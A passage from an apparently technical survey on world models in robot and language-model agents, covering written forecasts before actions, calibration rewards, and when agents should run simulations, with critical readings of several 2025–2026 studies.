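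This makes it harder for a prediction to meet the conditions for explicitly guiding an action. Simple-WAM's features exist before the action, and performance collapses without them, which is good evidence that they influence the action. But a person can't read them. *From World Models to World Action Models* notes that such features may not reveal whether a policy is using information about the future or only patterns associated with the task. Engineers could convert the implied average into an image, but it might be blurred and, like DreamerV3's decoded images, might omit something that influences the action. A later section discusses whether a person can rely on the finished videos of other systems.

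Neither study tested whether a prediction's content affects the action by replacing one plausible future with another. In the cup example, researchers could take a case where the model predicts that the cup will pass to the left of the glass, supply features from a video in which it passes to the right, and see whether the arm changes sides. Replacing the future with zeros, like using blank images with Agima, provides only weak evidence that the robot follows the particular future it has predicted.

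The benchmarks also leave out many of the situations in which detail should matter most. LIBERO and RoboTwin consist mainly of short tasks such as picking up, placing and stacking objects, and the scores measure completed tasks or subgoals. A blurred prediction may be enough for putting a bowl on a plate, but it may not show whether a cup will clear a glass by two millimetres, or whether a box pushed now will block a drawer the robot has to open ten minutes later. The matched comparison behind Simple-WAM also used only one video model, with 5 billion parameters and no prior training on large robot datasets. The paper leaves open whether the findings hold for larger models or for models with such training.

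## Language-model agents that write down the expected outcome before acting

A language-model agent reads observations, makes predictions and issues commands in text, so it can write what it expects to happen and then write its action. It doesn't need a second network to convert the prediction into an action, whereas a robot that predicts video has to turn pictures into motor commands. The agents described here mostly write one forecast and one action in a single pass. WebDreamer also predicts in text, but it makes separate calls to a language model to predict and score each candidate action.

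### One model as policy and world model

Let s be everything the agent has seen so far, z its written forecast, q its stated confidence that it will complete the task, and a its action. Each part depends on the text before it, so the probability of writing all three is

p(z, q, a | s) = p(z | s) · p(q | s, z) · p(a | s, z, q).

Here p(z | s) serves as a world model, p(q | s, z) estimates the chance of success, and p(a | s, z, q) is a policy that uses these predictions to choose an action. A single network computes all three.

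In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write down the expected outcome before acting, both when searching Wikipedia to answer questions and when running code to solve competition mathematics problems. The following invented trace shows the format for the question "How long is the river that flows through the city where Mozart was born?"

| Part | What the agent writes |
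|---|---|
| Forecast | The first search will name a city. A second will name its river, and a third may be necessary to find the length. |
| Keywords | birthplace, city, river, search, length |
| Analysis | Reference works cover all of these facts, but the city may have more than one river. |
| Confidence | 90% |
| Reasoning | I need to find the city first. |
| Action | Search for "Mozart birthplace" |

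When the search returns "Salzburg", the agent writes a new forecast and continues until it gives an answer.

The agent writes its forecast before naming an action, so the forecast describes what will happen if the agent follows its plan. Similarly, some robots generate a video of the finished task and then work out the movements. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a different order for agents that see images. The agent proposes an action, writes the state it expects to follow, and then commits to that action or a different one, so it can reject an action because of its predicted result.

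With either order, the model reads the forecast when it writes the action, so the action can depend on the forecast but doesn't have to. A later section discusses whether written reasoning reflects the real cause of an action.

### The form of foresight without the ability

The simplest way to build such an agent is to write forecasts into a few thousand example tasks and fine-tune (further train) a language model on them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tried this first. Their agent used the forecast format correctly in 99.86% of cases on the search tasks, but its average score on seven sets of questions was 37.4%, compared with 38.2% for an agent fine-tuned without forecasts.

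They call this the format-capability gap. One of their examples is the question "who threw the overalls in mistress murphy's chowder?", from an old comic song. The agent predicts, in effect, that it will run a search and the search will provide the answer. It states 100% confidence, then searches for the phrase together with "Hannah Potter", a name that doesn't appear in the question. The forecast would fit almost any question, so it can't help the agent choose a search.

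The drop from 38.2% to 37.4% is too small to show that the format does harm. The increments between scores suggest that six of the sets have about 500 questions each and the other has 125, which would give each average a standard error of about one percentage point. Two other models showed the same lack of benefit. After fine-tuning, adding forecasts changed the average from 25.8% to 26.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 45.5% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen scored 54.8% without forecasts and 53.5% with them.

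### Building the ability first

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has but is poor at creating a new one. They therefore started with mid-training, a large-scale training stage between learning from general text and fine-tuning for a task.

Researchers trained two versions of Youtu-LLM-2B, a partly trained model with 2 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of recorded agent work. For one version, they inserted summaries of what happened next at random points in some of the records. Another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote each summary after reading the rest of the record. The summary gave the steps ahead, what the agent still lacked, and an estimated chance of success. Youtu-LLM learned to produce the summary from only the preceding text, which requires some knowledge of how such tasks usually unfold.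 The summaries added only about 3 billion tokens, so both versions trained on nearly the same amount of text.

The instructions to DeepSeek prohibited "spoilers", so a summary could say that the agent should expect to find a candidate's name but couldn't give the name. Without this rule, Youtu-LLM would have learned to state facts it couldn't yet know. But the rule makes many forecasts closer to plans than predictions. Almost no observation could contradict "the first search will name a city", whereas "the river will probably be the Salzach" could turn out to be wrong.

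The next stage was fine-tuning on about 4,000 search records and 2,000 mathematics records, which taught the model to write a labelled forecast before each action. The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question several times, and training made the text of the better attempts more likely. The average search scores were:

| Mid-training | Agent writes forecasts | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
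|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | No | 38.2% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary records | Yes | 37.4% | 47.0% |
| With summaries of the future | No | 39.9% | 45.2% |
| With summaries of the future | Yes | 41.8% | 49.1% |
| With summaries of the future | Yes, with rewards for good forecasts | – | 50.6% |

The full method scored 4.5 points higher than the ordinary pipeline, which is more than sampling error is likely to explain. Longer responses are unlikely to be the main reason for the gain. Writing forecasts made the fine-tuned search agent's responses about 18% longer, and extra text can help a language model by giving it more computation before it acts, but forecasts added only 0.9 points after ordinary mid-training and reinforcement learning.

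The low score in the third row could mean that mid-training on summaries is useless unless the agent also writes forecasts when it acts. It could also be a result of conflicting training. Mid-training taught this model to write forecasts and fine-tuning then taught it to leave them out, which may have disrupted what it had learned.

In the final scores reported by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the full method beat the ordinary pipeline by an average of 5.7 points on the three sets of single-fact questions and 3.6 points on the four sets of questions that require several connected facts. Looking ahead should help most on the multi-fact questions, and the researchers report especially large gains there, but these scores don't support that claim. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better search queries or better reading of the results.

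The gains in mathematics were modest. On 90 competition problems, the average success rate per attempt rose from 28.0% with the ordinary pipeline to 29.5%. The share of problems that the agent solved at least once in 30 attempts rose from 52.2% to 60.0%, a difference of seven problems. The experiments with future summaries used only the 2-billion-parameter model. Larger models may already have more of the ability that mid-training supplied, so they could benefit less.

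### Why an honest confidence earns the most

During reinforcement learning, the forecast and the action receive different rewards. Part of the forecast's reward depends on whether its keywords appear in what happens next. This is meant to discourage made-up predictions, but the reward may be easy to earn. The keywords in the published traces include "search", "results" and "answer", which are likely to appear whatever the agent finds. The average search score was 50.6% with this reward and 50.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

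The other part rewards calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success. If I is 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

R = I − (q − I)².

An agent that states 80% confidence receives 1 − (0.8 − 1)² = 0.96 if it succeeds and 0 − 0.8² = −0.64 if it fails. Damani and colleagues (2025) had already used this formula in *Beyond Binary Rewards* to train models that answer a question and then state their confidence. They found that training with this reward improved calibration, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse because it doesn't penalise guessing.

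Suppose the agent's true chance of success is p. Its average reward is then

p [1 − (q − 1)²] + (1 − p)(−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form is largest when q equals p, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | 0% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

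An honest agent with probability p of success earns p² on average, so it also gains by becoming more likely to succeed. Not every formula that rewards honesty gives this incentive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, warns about replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit. If an agent has a 50% chance of success and says so, its average reward under the logarithmic version is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, the agent would average 0.25 by being honest, compared with 0 for failing deliberately.

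The formula gives the agent a reason to be calibrated, but it doesn't guarantee that training succeeds. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues illustrate their agent's calibration with example traces. In one, the agent has to find an organisation connected with both *Something Wicked This Way Comes* and *Toby Tyler*. It starts at 95% confidence, and its later forecasts move between 40% and 90% as its searches fail. The correct answer is Disney, but the agent eventually answers "Delta Tau Delta" with 5% confidence. A person who saw that forecast would have had reason to distrust the answer. The agent still gave it, although it may have run out of turns.

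### The bonus for high confidence

The agent's reasoning and actions receive a reward for a correct final answer, plus a bonus that depends on the confidence it stated at that step:

A_policy = A_answer + ω · A_confidence.

Each A compares one attempt with the others at the same question, and ω sets the size of the bonus. The bonus gives feedback at every step rather than only after the final answer. It doesn't train the words that state the confidence, so it doesn't encourage the agent to write 100% every time. The calibration reward trains those words and penalises inflated numbers.

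The formula has a less obvious weakness. The agent states its confidence before it reasons and acts, so nothing it does later in that step can change the number. Suppose it has written 90% and is equally likely to search for Mozart's birthplace or for rivers in Austria. Whichever search it tries receives the same bonus, which makes that search more likely and the other less likely. Over many attempts, these changes cancel out. For any bonus c that is fixed before the action, the average update is

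Σ p(a | s, z, q) · c · ∇ ln p(a | s, z, q) = c · ∇ Σ p(a | s, z, q) = 0, summed over a.

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's parameters that increases the quantity after it fastest. The result is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. In practice, the bonus could still affect training through random variation or limits on the size of each update, but it contains no information about which action is better. The paper doesn't include this calculation.

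The reported tests don't establish whether the bonus helps. Average search scores were 49.1% with ω at 0, 50.0% at 0.1, 50.6% at 0.2 and 49.2% at 0.5. But the results with ω at 0 match those of ordinary reinforcement learning on all seven sets, so that run apparently lacked the calibration and keyword rewards too. Any of the three could have produced the improvement.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training bonus that differs between actions. At each training step, the agent proposes several actions. A separate world model predicts in writing the observation each would produce, and a critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted situation. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions with higher estimates. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, success rose from 63.5% with a standard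 reinforcement learning method to 87.5%. After training, the agent acts without using the world model or having to write forecasts.

### Learning to predict without writing predictions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses prediction only in training, but with a simpler method. It starts with records of experts doing a task. At each point in a record, the agent tries several other actions and saves what happens, such as the error message after it enters an invalid date. The language model first learns to predict these results, then to imitate the experts.

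This gives the agent experience of mistakes that the experts never made. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Task | Imitation only | Prediction, then imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar versions | 63.3% | 78.1% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% |
| Planning a trip (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% |
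| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% |

Prediction training improved all three models' scores on all eight main sets of tasks. The advantage remained after reinforcement learning in the three environments where Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried it. So a language model can benefit from learning what its actions do even if it never writes a forecast, much as Fast-WAM benefits from learning to predict video.

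The same paper contains a close parallel to the format-capability gap. When a model was fine-tuned on explanations of the experts' actions that were written without seeing the results of other actions, its success rate on shopping tasks fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When the explanations compared the observed results of the expert's action and the alternatives, success rose to 58.2%. In both cases the model learned to write reasoning before acting, but only the second set of explanations used evidence about consequences.

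Zhang, Zhou and colleagues adapted the prediction method from *Early Experience* to their search tasks. After reinforcement learning, the adapted method scored 48.4%, compared with 50.6% for their full method. The 2.2-point difference is weak evidence for writing forecasts at run time, because each score has a standard error of about one point. The comparison is also uneven, because only the full method had the special mid-training.

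*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, tests whether practising prediction prepares a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, to act. The model learned to predict the next observation after a single action, such as the output of a terminal command, without making any tool calls. The team then tested it directly on tasks that require many actions. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 62.3% to 71.3% on BFCL v4, a test of calling software functions that weren't part of the prediction training.

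In one task, the model had to configure a mail server that kept rejecting a mailing-list address. Before prediction training, it wrote that the server would decide where to send the mail before checking that the recipient existed. It kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients and completed the task. Across Terminal-Bench, the share of predictions in the model's reasoning that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

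The Qwen team concludes that better prediction caused the better performance. But training can change many things at once, as Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. In one version, they rewarded it for predicting the true observation. In another, they replaced the true observation with one from a different moment, so the model was learning to give wrong answers. In a third, they ignored the prediction and flipped a coin to decide the reward:

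| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training on mismatched observations kept almost 90% of the gain, even though it made the model's predictions much worse. When the game stopped listing the permitted actions, the model trained on true observations completed fewer tasks than either of the other trained versions.

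Part of the explanation may be that the model was so poor before training, when 63% of its steps failed to execute an action and it often repeated steps. All three kinds of training greatly reduced both problems and made the model more likely to consider several actions before choosing one. An agent that has already learned to act by imitation, like those in *Early Experience*, has less to gain from such general improvements. The results from Che and colleagues show that claims that gains come from prediction need a comparison with false predictions, which neither *Early Experience* nor *Qwen-AgentWorld* includes among its main tests. However, Che and colleagues tested different training methods from the one in *Early Experience*, so their results don't show that its gains are unrelated to prediction.

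One of their traces also shows that an agent can act against its own written prediction. The agent has to heat an apple and is standing at an open microwave. It writes that the microwave won't work because there is no apple inside, considers using the stove, and then heats the apple in the microwave. The action succeeds, contrary to the prediction.

### Predictions that the next observation can correct

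The agent in *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) designs molecules that should score well on five properties, including how easy they are to make. For each candidate, it writes the molecule's chemical formula as a line of text, predicts its scores, and then calls a program that calculates them. The agent can see its errors before it proposes the next molecule, whereas a search agent has to wait until the end of the task to learn whether its confidence was justified.

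Li, Ran and colleagues call the method "predict-then-act". The agent chooses a molecule before predicting its scores, so the "act" is calling the program. The agent is also instructed to make this call immediately after stating a candidate. A prediction of poor scores is therefore unlikely to stop the agent from testing that molecule, although the prediction error may help it choose a better one next. Agima's generated images have a similar limit.

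The table shows the average score of the best molecule after 3,000 evaluations, without any additional training of the language model:

| Agent | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no tools | 3.97 | 3.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 4.09 | 4.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, several rounds with tools | 4.07 | 4.33 |

Only the improvement in the last row is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Unlike in the search tasks, simply asking for predictions helped here, probably because the agent predicts specific numbers and soon sees the correct ones. Predictions made little difference in the versions without tools, where the model proposes molecules in a single round and can't revise them in response to its errors.

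Reinforcement learning raised the score only slightly further, to 4.39. Its reward for each candidate combines the molecule's quality s with the accuracy of the prediction:

r = (1 − α) s + α (1 − D),

where D is the size of the prediction error and α sets how much accuracy counts. An attempt receives the highest r among its candidates. This can favour a poor molecule that is easy to predict. If α were 0.5, a molecule with a quality of 0.3 and a perfect prediction would earn 0.65, while one with a quality of 0.8 and an error of 0.6 would earn 0.60. A small α reduces this problem but gives the model less reason to predict accurately.

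Li, Ran and colleagues also tried the method on ALFWorld, where success rose from 30.0% to 43.6%. They describe this test as preliminary.

### A language model as the training environment

A model that predicts observations can also replace the environment while another agent trains. The agent writes a command, the model writes what the computer would have displayed, and the agent continues from there without having to predict anything itself. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses its largest model, with 397 billion parameters, to simulate the environment in this way.

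The main advantage of the simulator is that developers can use it to create situations that rarely occur. For example, they can tell it to return an error or to leave out part of a result so that the agent has to ask again. On Tool Decathlon, a test that covers 32 software applications, an agent scored 32.4% before training, 31.5% after training in the simulator without such instructions, and 36.1% after training with them. The instructions also describe hidden facts about the environment, such as the contents of a database, so part of the benefit probably comes from more consistent simulation.

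For search tasks, the Qwen team had the simulator invent fictional worlds with their own companies, products and statistics, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. The simulated search results also left out full answers, so the agent had to open pages to find them. After 60 steps of training, the agent scored about 50% on a test that used real websites, compared with about 46% for an agent trained with a real search engine.

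The agent trained in simulation also learned to open more pages, about 4 per task, up from 2.5, while the other agent opened only 1.5. The first agent became more thorough because the simulator was less helpful than a real search engine. A simulator that made pages unrealistically informative could likewise lead an agent to learn bad habits.

### How much the forecast should include

A simulator has to write out everything the agent would see, including file names and error messages, but an agent that forecasts for its own use can leave most of this out. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that it should, because predicting every word of future observations uses the model's capacity on formatting and lets errors build up. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a similar approach for a separate model that advises an agent. That model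 is instructed to describe only the next observation, in a few short sentences of plain language without object identifiers.

The length of an observation is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues point out that opening a cabinet may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may produce only a brief confirmation, even if the task requires a hot mug. If a model is trained to predict every word equally well, much more of its training will go to predicting the cabinet's contents. In the mail-server example, the useful part of the prediction was one fact about the order in which the server does things.

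But a summary can also leave out the details that matter most. Gao and colleagues had an agent propose four actions at a time in ALFWorld and choose one by having the critic evaluate the observation that would follow each. The agent completed 70.4% of tasks when the critic evaluated the true observations, 66.4% when it evaluated predicted ones, and 56.9% when the agent took the most common of its four proposals. The predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

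The new objects still mattered. When Gao and colleagues deleted them from the true observations, success fell from 70.4% to 59.1%, below the rate with imperfect predictions. A reasonable guess about what is in a drawer may therefore be more useful than an accurate statement that the drawer will open. This counts against forecasts that avoid specifics, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' ban on spoilers encourages. An agent could instead name the likely possibilities and say how uncertain it is about each.

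These studies differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so they can't establish how detailed the forecasts should be. A direct test would be to train the same agent several times with forecasts of the same events, changing only how specific the forecasts are.

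## When an agent should simulate and what it does with the result

Many planning agents run their world model before every decision, as *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) points out. An agent can instead treat the model as a tool and simulate only when a decision seems to need it. It must then decide whether to simulate, which action to test, how far ahead to look, how to interpret the result and when to stop. A bad choice at any of these points can waste an accurate prediction.

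### When a simulation is worth its cost

Suppose the arm can either slide the cup around the wine glass or lift the cup along a slow, safe route. Sliding earns 10 points if the glass stays up and loses 20 if it falls, while lifting always earns 6. If the agent thinks sliding has a 90% chance of being safe, the expected score for sliding is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so without a simulation it slides the cup.

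A perfect simulation would show whether the glass falls. The agent would then slide in 90% of cases and lift in the other 10%, for an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The simulation is worth 2.6 points, and the agent should run it if the time and computation cost less than that. The value depends on what the agent already believes:

| Chance that sliding is safe | Best score without simulating | Average score with a perfect simulation | Value of simulating |
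|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 (lift) | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 6 (lift) | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 7 (slide) | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 9.7 (slide) | 9.96 | 0.26 |

Simulating is worth little when the agent is nearly sure which action is better, and nothing when no result could change its choice. Errors in the simulator also reduce the value. If the simulator predicts only one in five real falls and never predicts a false one, the value in the 90% row drops from 2.6 points to about 0.5. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) applies the same rule to planning by language-model agents, and counts the instability caused by too much replanning as a further drawback.

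Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Much to Imagine*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of simulation. A vision-language model answered questions about photographs, and a world model could generate views of the scene from other positions. The vision-language model answered 62.0% of the questions correctly without generated views and 66.6% when it always used them, but always using them took about 30 times as long. It would have reached 75.3% if it had used the views only where they led to a correct answer. These figures imply that the views corrected wrong answers on 13.3% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 8.7%.

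If an ordinary answer takes one unit of time, simulating for every question takes 29 extra units per question and yields 0.046 more correct answers per question, or about 630 extra units for each additional correct answer. Simulating only for the 13.3% of questions that benefit would take 29 extra units for each additional correct answer. No agent can identify those questions perfectly in advance, so the difference is an upper limit on the time an agent could save by choosing well when to simulate.

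### An exact simulator that rarely helped

An accurate simulation that consumes no resources shouldn't lower the average score of an agent that uses it well, because the agent could always ignore the result. Qian and colleagues tested the effect of simulation in practice on nine vision-language models. In four interactive tasks, the models had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole (FrozenLake), find an object in a simulated building, move objects with a simulated robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles. The models also answered four sets of questions about spatial relations in images.

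The researchers ran each model with the simulator hidden, optional or compulsory. In the interactive tasks, the simulator copied the environment's current state and carried out the proposed actions in the copy. Prediction error therefore can't explain any failure there. For the questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a video generator that does make mistakes. The average success rates on the interactive tasks were:

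| Model | Episodes with a simulation, when optional | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
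| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved with the optional simulator, and only slightly. GPT-5's clearest gain was on FrozenLake, where its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89.

Small differences in this table mean little, because each model attempted each task only once per condition and many outcomes changed for reasons unrelated to simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in one of 300 navigation episodes, yet it succeeded in 46 episodes that it had failed in the hidden condition and failed in 47 where it had succeeded. Random variation or the longer instructions must account for nearly all of these changes. The same problem affects the paper's counts of cases where the simulator "helps" or "hurts".

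GPT-5 never used the optional simulator, GPT-4o used it for 0.2% of the questions, and the two Llama models used it for about 37%. No model's average accuracy changed by more than about one percentage point. GPT-5's result isn't evidence about whether simulated images are useful, since the model didn't generate any.

Compulsory simulation lowered every model's average on the interactive tasks. This may be partly because episodes were limited to 15 turns and the published procedure counts each simulation as a turn, leaving fewer turns for actions. GPT-4o-mini ran an average of 12.3 simulations in episodes lasting 14.4 turns, which would leave about two turns for actions. Qian and colleagues don't think the number of turns explains the differences in performance, but the average episode lasted 7 to 10 turns when the simulator was hidden and 11 to 14 when it was compulsory.

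Two other results fit this explanation. On the questions, where one simulation is enough and turns are not scarce, compulsory use lowered average accuracy by at most four points. On FrozenLake, where GPT-5's episodes were short, its success rate rose to 0.91 with compulsory simulation, higher than with optional use. GPT-5 ran a simulation in 94% of the compulsory episodes, so this result is better evidence than the optional result that looking ahead helped it.

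Qian and colleagues also found that episodes with more simulations succeeded less often. They interpret repeated simulation as a sign of unresolved confusion. But hard puzzles may cause both more simulation and more failure, and episodes that go badly last longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to simulate. Researchers would have to vary the number of simulations on the same puzzles to separate these effects.

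### Three points of failure

Qian and colleagues examined 60 cases by hand to find out why simulation helped or hurt, then used GPT-4o to label the rest. GPT-4o's main explanation matched the human one in about 82% of the 60 cases. The researchers concluded that agents go wrong in deciding what to ask, how to interpret the answer and how to act on it.

An agent often uses the simulator to confirm its first guess. The instructions for compulsory simulation even include an example in which an agent has two photographs and must decide whether a chair moved left or right. The agent generates a video of the chair moving left, sees that the result resembles the second photograph, and answers "left". It never simulates the chair moving right, which might have matched equally well. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that fits the observation best.

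Interpretation fails when the agent treats a defect in the simulation as a fact about the world. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a generated view leaves out a white table that matters to the question, so an agent that trusts the view may reason as if the table weren't there. Vague requests make such errors more likely, because the generator has to fill in whatever the agent didn't specify. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) tested how well models reason about indoor scenes from imagined views and found that even accurate images don't guarantee a correct interpretation.

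Even an agent that understands the result may not use it to make progress. Qian and colleagues describe agents that keep simulating and revising their plans, or that repeat the same actions. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in nearly every interactive episode, 4.8 times on average, and its success rate fell by eight points. The calculation with the cup suggests that an agent should stop simulating once no likely result would change its choice, or once the expected improvement is too small to justify another simulation.

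### Newer models and training in when to simulate

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with a newer model. It gave Gemini 3 Flash access to a video world model for questions about mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Gemini often didn't use the simulator even when its instructions encouraged it to, and forcing it to didn't reliably improve its answers. Both findings resemble the earlier ones. However, this simulator can generate convincing videos of the wrong outcome, so the second finding could be due to bad predictions as well as bad use of them.

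There is some indirect evidence that the best models as of December 2026 do better. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 attempted simulated robot tasks three times. With access to the simulator's exact state, its score rose from 0.34 on the first attempt to 0.41 on the third. With only the observations a real robot would have, it rose from 0.14 to 0.22. Opus 5.5 can use accurate information about a simulated world, but the experiment didn't test whether it simulates actions before taking them when doing so would help.

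Zhou and colleagues trained a model to make these decisions. For each question, the model chooses whether to simulate, writes a request, and judges the resulting video as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain. It can try up to three times before it answers. During training, a second model that can see a video of the true outcome gives the reward

R = I − λ₁N − λ₂F_accept − λ₃F_reject,

where I is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, N is the number of simulations, F_accept is 1 if the model accepted a misleading video, and F_reject is 1 if it rejected a useful one. The λs set the size of each penalty. Accuracy was 10.5 percentage points above the baseline on the puzzles and 10.8 points above it on questions about real-world videos. This suggests that models can learn to use an unreliable simulator, at least on the kinds of question they trained on.

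Yu and colleagues give the agent 1 point for a correct answer, subtract 0.1 for each simulated movement, and subtract 0.5 for a wrong answer given without simulating. The last penalty is meant to stop the agent from learning never to simulate, but it also encourages some useless simulations. If the agent has a chance q of answering correctly whether or not it simulates, answering directly earns 1.5q − 0.5 on average, while simulating one movement first earns q − 0.1, which is higher whenever q is below 0.8.

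The results are consistent with this. Training raised accuracy from 61.3% to 69.3%, but also raised the average number of calls to the world model from 1.8 to 3.0 per question. A larger model without this training scored 68.0% with only 0.64 calls. All these versions simulated far less than an earlier system, which explored many views for every question and scored 66.7% with 12.3 calls.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

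*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a language-model agent choose the rollout length before each real action, to balance the drawbacks of short and long rollouts. The agent picks a number of steps, K, which can be zero. It then proposes an action, a separate language model predicts the next state in text, and the two alternate until they have imagined K steps. The agent checks the imagined sequence for problems and chooses its real action, which may differ from the one it imagined first.

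In one version, the agent's language model chooses K without further training. In the other, it learns to choose, starting from records of experts doing the task. These records show the expert's action a* in each state s, but not how far anyone should look ahead. Liu and colleagues therefore label each state with the K that maximises

ln p(a* | s, τ_K) − λK,

where τ_K is the imagined sequence and λ is the cost of each step. Suppose the agent would choose the expert's action with probability 0.40 without looking ahead, 0.60 after one imagined step and 0.66 after two. If λ is 0.15, the scores are about −0.92, −0.66 and −0.72, so the label is one step. The second step helps, but by too little to justify its cost.

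These labels may overstate how useful looking ahead is, because the imagined sequences follow the expert's own actions and so may reveal the action the agent has to predict. A later stage of reinforcement learning could correct this, because the agent then imagines its own actions and receives the task's reward minus a penalty for each imagined step.

The success rates with the language model Qwen3-8B were:

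| Agent | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science experiments, unfamiliar versions (ScienceWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and acts, no training | 19.3% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Chooses K, no training | 41.4% | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| Imitates experts | 70.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Practises prediction in training only | 82.1% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Learns to choose K | 88.6% | 57.0% | 68.1% |

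The gain without training is large, but the world model used had been trained on expert demonstrations and other attempts at the same tasks, so it could have given the agent knowledge of the environment as well as foresight. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without this training, the agent did noticeably worse.

The last two rows bear on whether prediction is still useful after training. The method in the fourth row resembles the one in *Early Experience*, whose agents practise predicting but don't have to predict when they act. The agent that looks ahead beat the agent trained with the fourth row's method on all three sets of tasks, although its lead on ALFWorld was nine tasks out of 140. It was also the only one of the two trained with reinforcement learning. Without that stage, its success rate on ALFWorld fell from 88.6% to 71.4%, only one task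 better than plain imitation. The main comparisons don't include an agent with the same reinforcement learning and no lookahead, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

The evidence for varying K, the number of steps an agent looks ahead, is stronger. Agents with a fixed K did best at a moderate value and worse beyond it, while the agent that adjusted K succeeded more often with less computation. It also beat agents that chose K at random, so the benefit came from matching K to the situation. On ALFWorld, the predicted states became less accurate with every step, and success peaked at three steps.

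Imagine-then-Plan addresses how far ahead to look, but not which actions to compare. The agent imagines one sequence of the actions it already favours, so it may still use the simulator to confirm its first guess.

### Gathering evidence before predicting

A simulator for a company's computer system needs facts that don't fit in a single prompt. To predict what happens when an agent cancels an order, the simulator may need the customer's record, the account type and the relevant refund policy. Engineers often can't copy the whole system for testing, and the agent can't try several cancellations on the live system.

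*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulator itself an agent. When the main agent proposes an action, the simulator uses read-only tools to look up relevant facts in the live system. After at most six such steps, it writes the response it expects, using a short program for exact operations such as replacing text in a document. The main agent continues from that response as if it were real. It can work through several complete attempts this way and then carry out only the most promising one.

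Their argument for looking things up one at a time is mathematical. Suppose the decisive fact lies at the end of a chain of D lookups, and each lookup reveals which of K records to read next. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most D + 1 reads. One that has to choose all its reads in advance needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) K^D,

where δ is the error rate it can tolerate and β is the size of the decisive fact in bits. With three lookups, ten possibilities at each, an error rate of 10% and a ten-bit fact, the numbers are 4 and 800. This is an extreme case, because real databases usually have indexes and naming patterns that narrow the search.

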